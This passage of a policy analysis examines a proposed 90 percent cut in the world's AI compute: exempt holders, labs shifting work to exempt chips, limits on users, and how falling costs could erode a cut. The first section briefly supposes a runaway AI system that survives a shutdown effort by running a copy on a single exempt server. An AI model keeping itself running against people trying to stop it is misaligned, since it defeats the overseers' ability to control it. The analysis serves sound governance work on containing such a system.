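The numbers would be lower for AI agents, which can work on a task for hours and use far more compute than a person asking a few questions. But the exempt tenth could still keep a great deal of AI in use. Exempt holders could run open-weight models, which anyone can download and Epoch AI describes as not too far behind the best. They could run a frontier lab's private models only with the lab's cooperation or a stolen copy.

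This could be an advantage, since a hospital could keep using a model it depended on, but it is a serious weakness in the emergency Buterin has in mind, in which people are trying to stop a runaway system. Cutting 90 percent of the world's compute would limit what such a system could do, because far fewer copies of it could run, but a single exempt server might be enough to keep one copy going.

### Displacement to exempt holders

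Displacement happens when work stopped by a cut moves to chips that are still running. OpenAI and Anthropic are well prepared for this because they are used to finding new suppliers, and both have added cloud providers since 2025. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, even though xAI is a competitor. The labs inside Google, Meta and SpaceX get most of their compute from their parent companies, but they would probably look for exempt chips too if a cut stopped that supply.

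The five developers in the first table together used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, three times the 2 million that a cut could leave running. Many other businesses around the world would want the same chips. Demand was already high without a cut, since the hourly price of a GPU rose about 30 percent in early 2026.

The labs can also pay well for compute. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Public research had roughly 333,000 H100e in November 2026. If Anthropic spent its whole budget on those chips, it could offer nearly $14 an hour for each H100e. Epoch AI estimated that a Hopper GPU cost $2 an hour in 2025. A cut would reduce the labs' income as well as their compute, so they could not keep spending at that rate for long without help from investors, but they could raise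 prices for whatever service they still offered.

A university would find such offers hard to refuse. Anthropic's deal for the two Colossus sites costs up to $15 billion a year, or at most $5.70 an hour for each H100e. At that price, 500 H100s would earn $25 million a year, more than the roughly $17.5 million they cost to buy.

Smaller neoclouds would not need to change their business, since they already rent out chips and several have contracts with Microsoft, Meta or Anthropic. Displacement would be slower at universities and in company fleets, where the owners have their own work to do and no staff to serve outside customers. This is another reason to exempt universities and companies before the neoclouds.

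### Binding users as well as owners

A cut could include rules for users, so that frontier labs could not get around it by renting exempt chips. Governments could forbid named companies from using these chips, or limit how much computing any customer may do on them. The US rule on supplying Chinese companies from overseas data centres already works in a similar way.

Rules for compute users could not replace an order to owners. The five developers used about 38 percent of the 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, so banning all five from using any compute would fall far short of 90 percent, even if nobody else rented the chips they gave up.

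User rules look more promising as an addition. The largest customers sign multi-year contracts for thousands of chips, so a cloud company will almost certainly notice them. Finding a customer that hides is harder, because the cloud company would need to know who owns the customer and who its affiliates are. If the customer resells compute, the cloud company would also need the names of the final users.

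No cloud provider can see what a customer rents from other providers. If governments limited every customer to 1,000 H100s during a two-year cut, each customer could still do 2.5 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than training GPT-4 took. A developer would need about 52 such accounts, presumably under different names, to do 1.3 × 10^27. To find them, governments would have to combine the records of all exempt clouds and check whether supposedly separate customers were training the same model. Methods like DiLoCo would make this harder because the accounts could train one model without exchanging much data.

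"User" is also hard to define. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on compute that Epoch AI thinks may equal up to a quarter of what OpenAI uses directly. OpenAI does not pay for those chips, and since April 2026 it has received no share of the revenue. A rule based on contracts and payments would count Microsoft as the user, even though the model is OpenAI's. A lab could make a similar arrangement with an exempt cloud, so the rule would have to depend on whose model is running as well as who pays.

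A much simpler rule could apply to universities and company fleets, letting holders use their chips for their own work but not rent them out. Inspectors could look for new payments and outside accounts without reading any research data. Joint projects would be the main loophole, since universities often do research with companies. A government could allow projects that began before the cut and require approval for new ones.

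### Whether falling costs would undo a cut

AI is getting cheaper so quickly that a tenth of the compute might soon do what all of it did before. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

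The formula for how many years of growth a cut undoes would also give the time needed to make up for the cut, if the yearly growth were replaced with the yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given score. This assumes that the compute needed to reach that score falls as fast as the cost.

*The Price of Progress* (2025), a separate study, finds a slower fall, by a factor of five to ten a year. Roodman and Bye also find that the pace depends on how long ago AI first reached a given score.

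| Estimate | Yearly fall in cost | Time to make up for the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 11 months |
| Scores AI has only just reached | 75-fold | 6 months |
| Scores AI reached two years earlier | 4.7-fold | 18 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | 5- to 10-fold | 12–17 months |

On any of these figures, exempt holders could run as much AI of a fixed quality as the whole world could before the cut, and they could do so before a two-year pause ended. This is a strong objection if the trend continues, but there are several reasons to expect the trend to slow.

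Price is an imperfect measure of compute. Companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up, so part of the early fall in price is a fall in profit. Investors may also be covering some of the cost. During a cut, chips would be scarce and prices would probably rise, even if models became more efficient.

Better hardware explains another part of the 13-fold fall. According to Epoch AI, the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. Exempt holders would lose this gain if the cut also stopped new chips from going into service. Without it, the fall would be about 8.7-fold, which would still make up for the cut in 13 months.

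The largest effect would probably be on research, because finding cheaper methods takes many experiments and the companies that run most of them would have lost most of their compute. Few new models would reach higher scores, so the existing scores would also get older, and the fall in cost would move towards the slower rate of 4.7-fold a year or below it.

Exempt holders could still make some progress, because they could adopt efficient methods that others had published before the cut and test many ideas on small models. If the compute needed for a given score halved each year, making up for a 90 percent cut would take 3.3 years, much longer than the one or two years Buterin proposes. If it fell 4.7-fold each year, making up for the cut would take only 18 months, so a two-year cut would need to deepen over time to remain effective.
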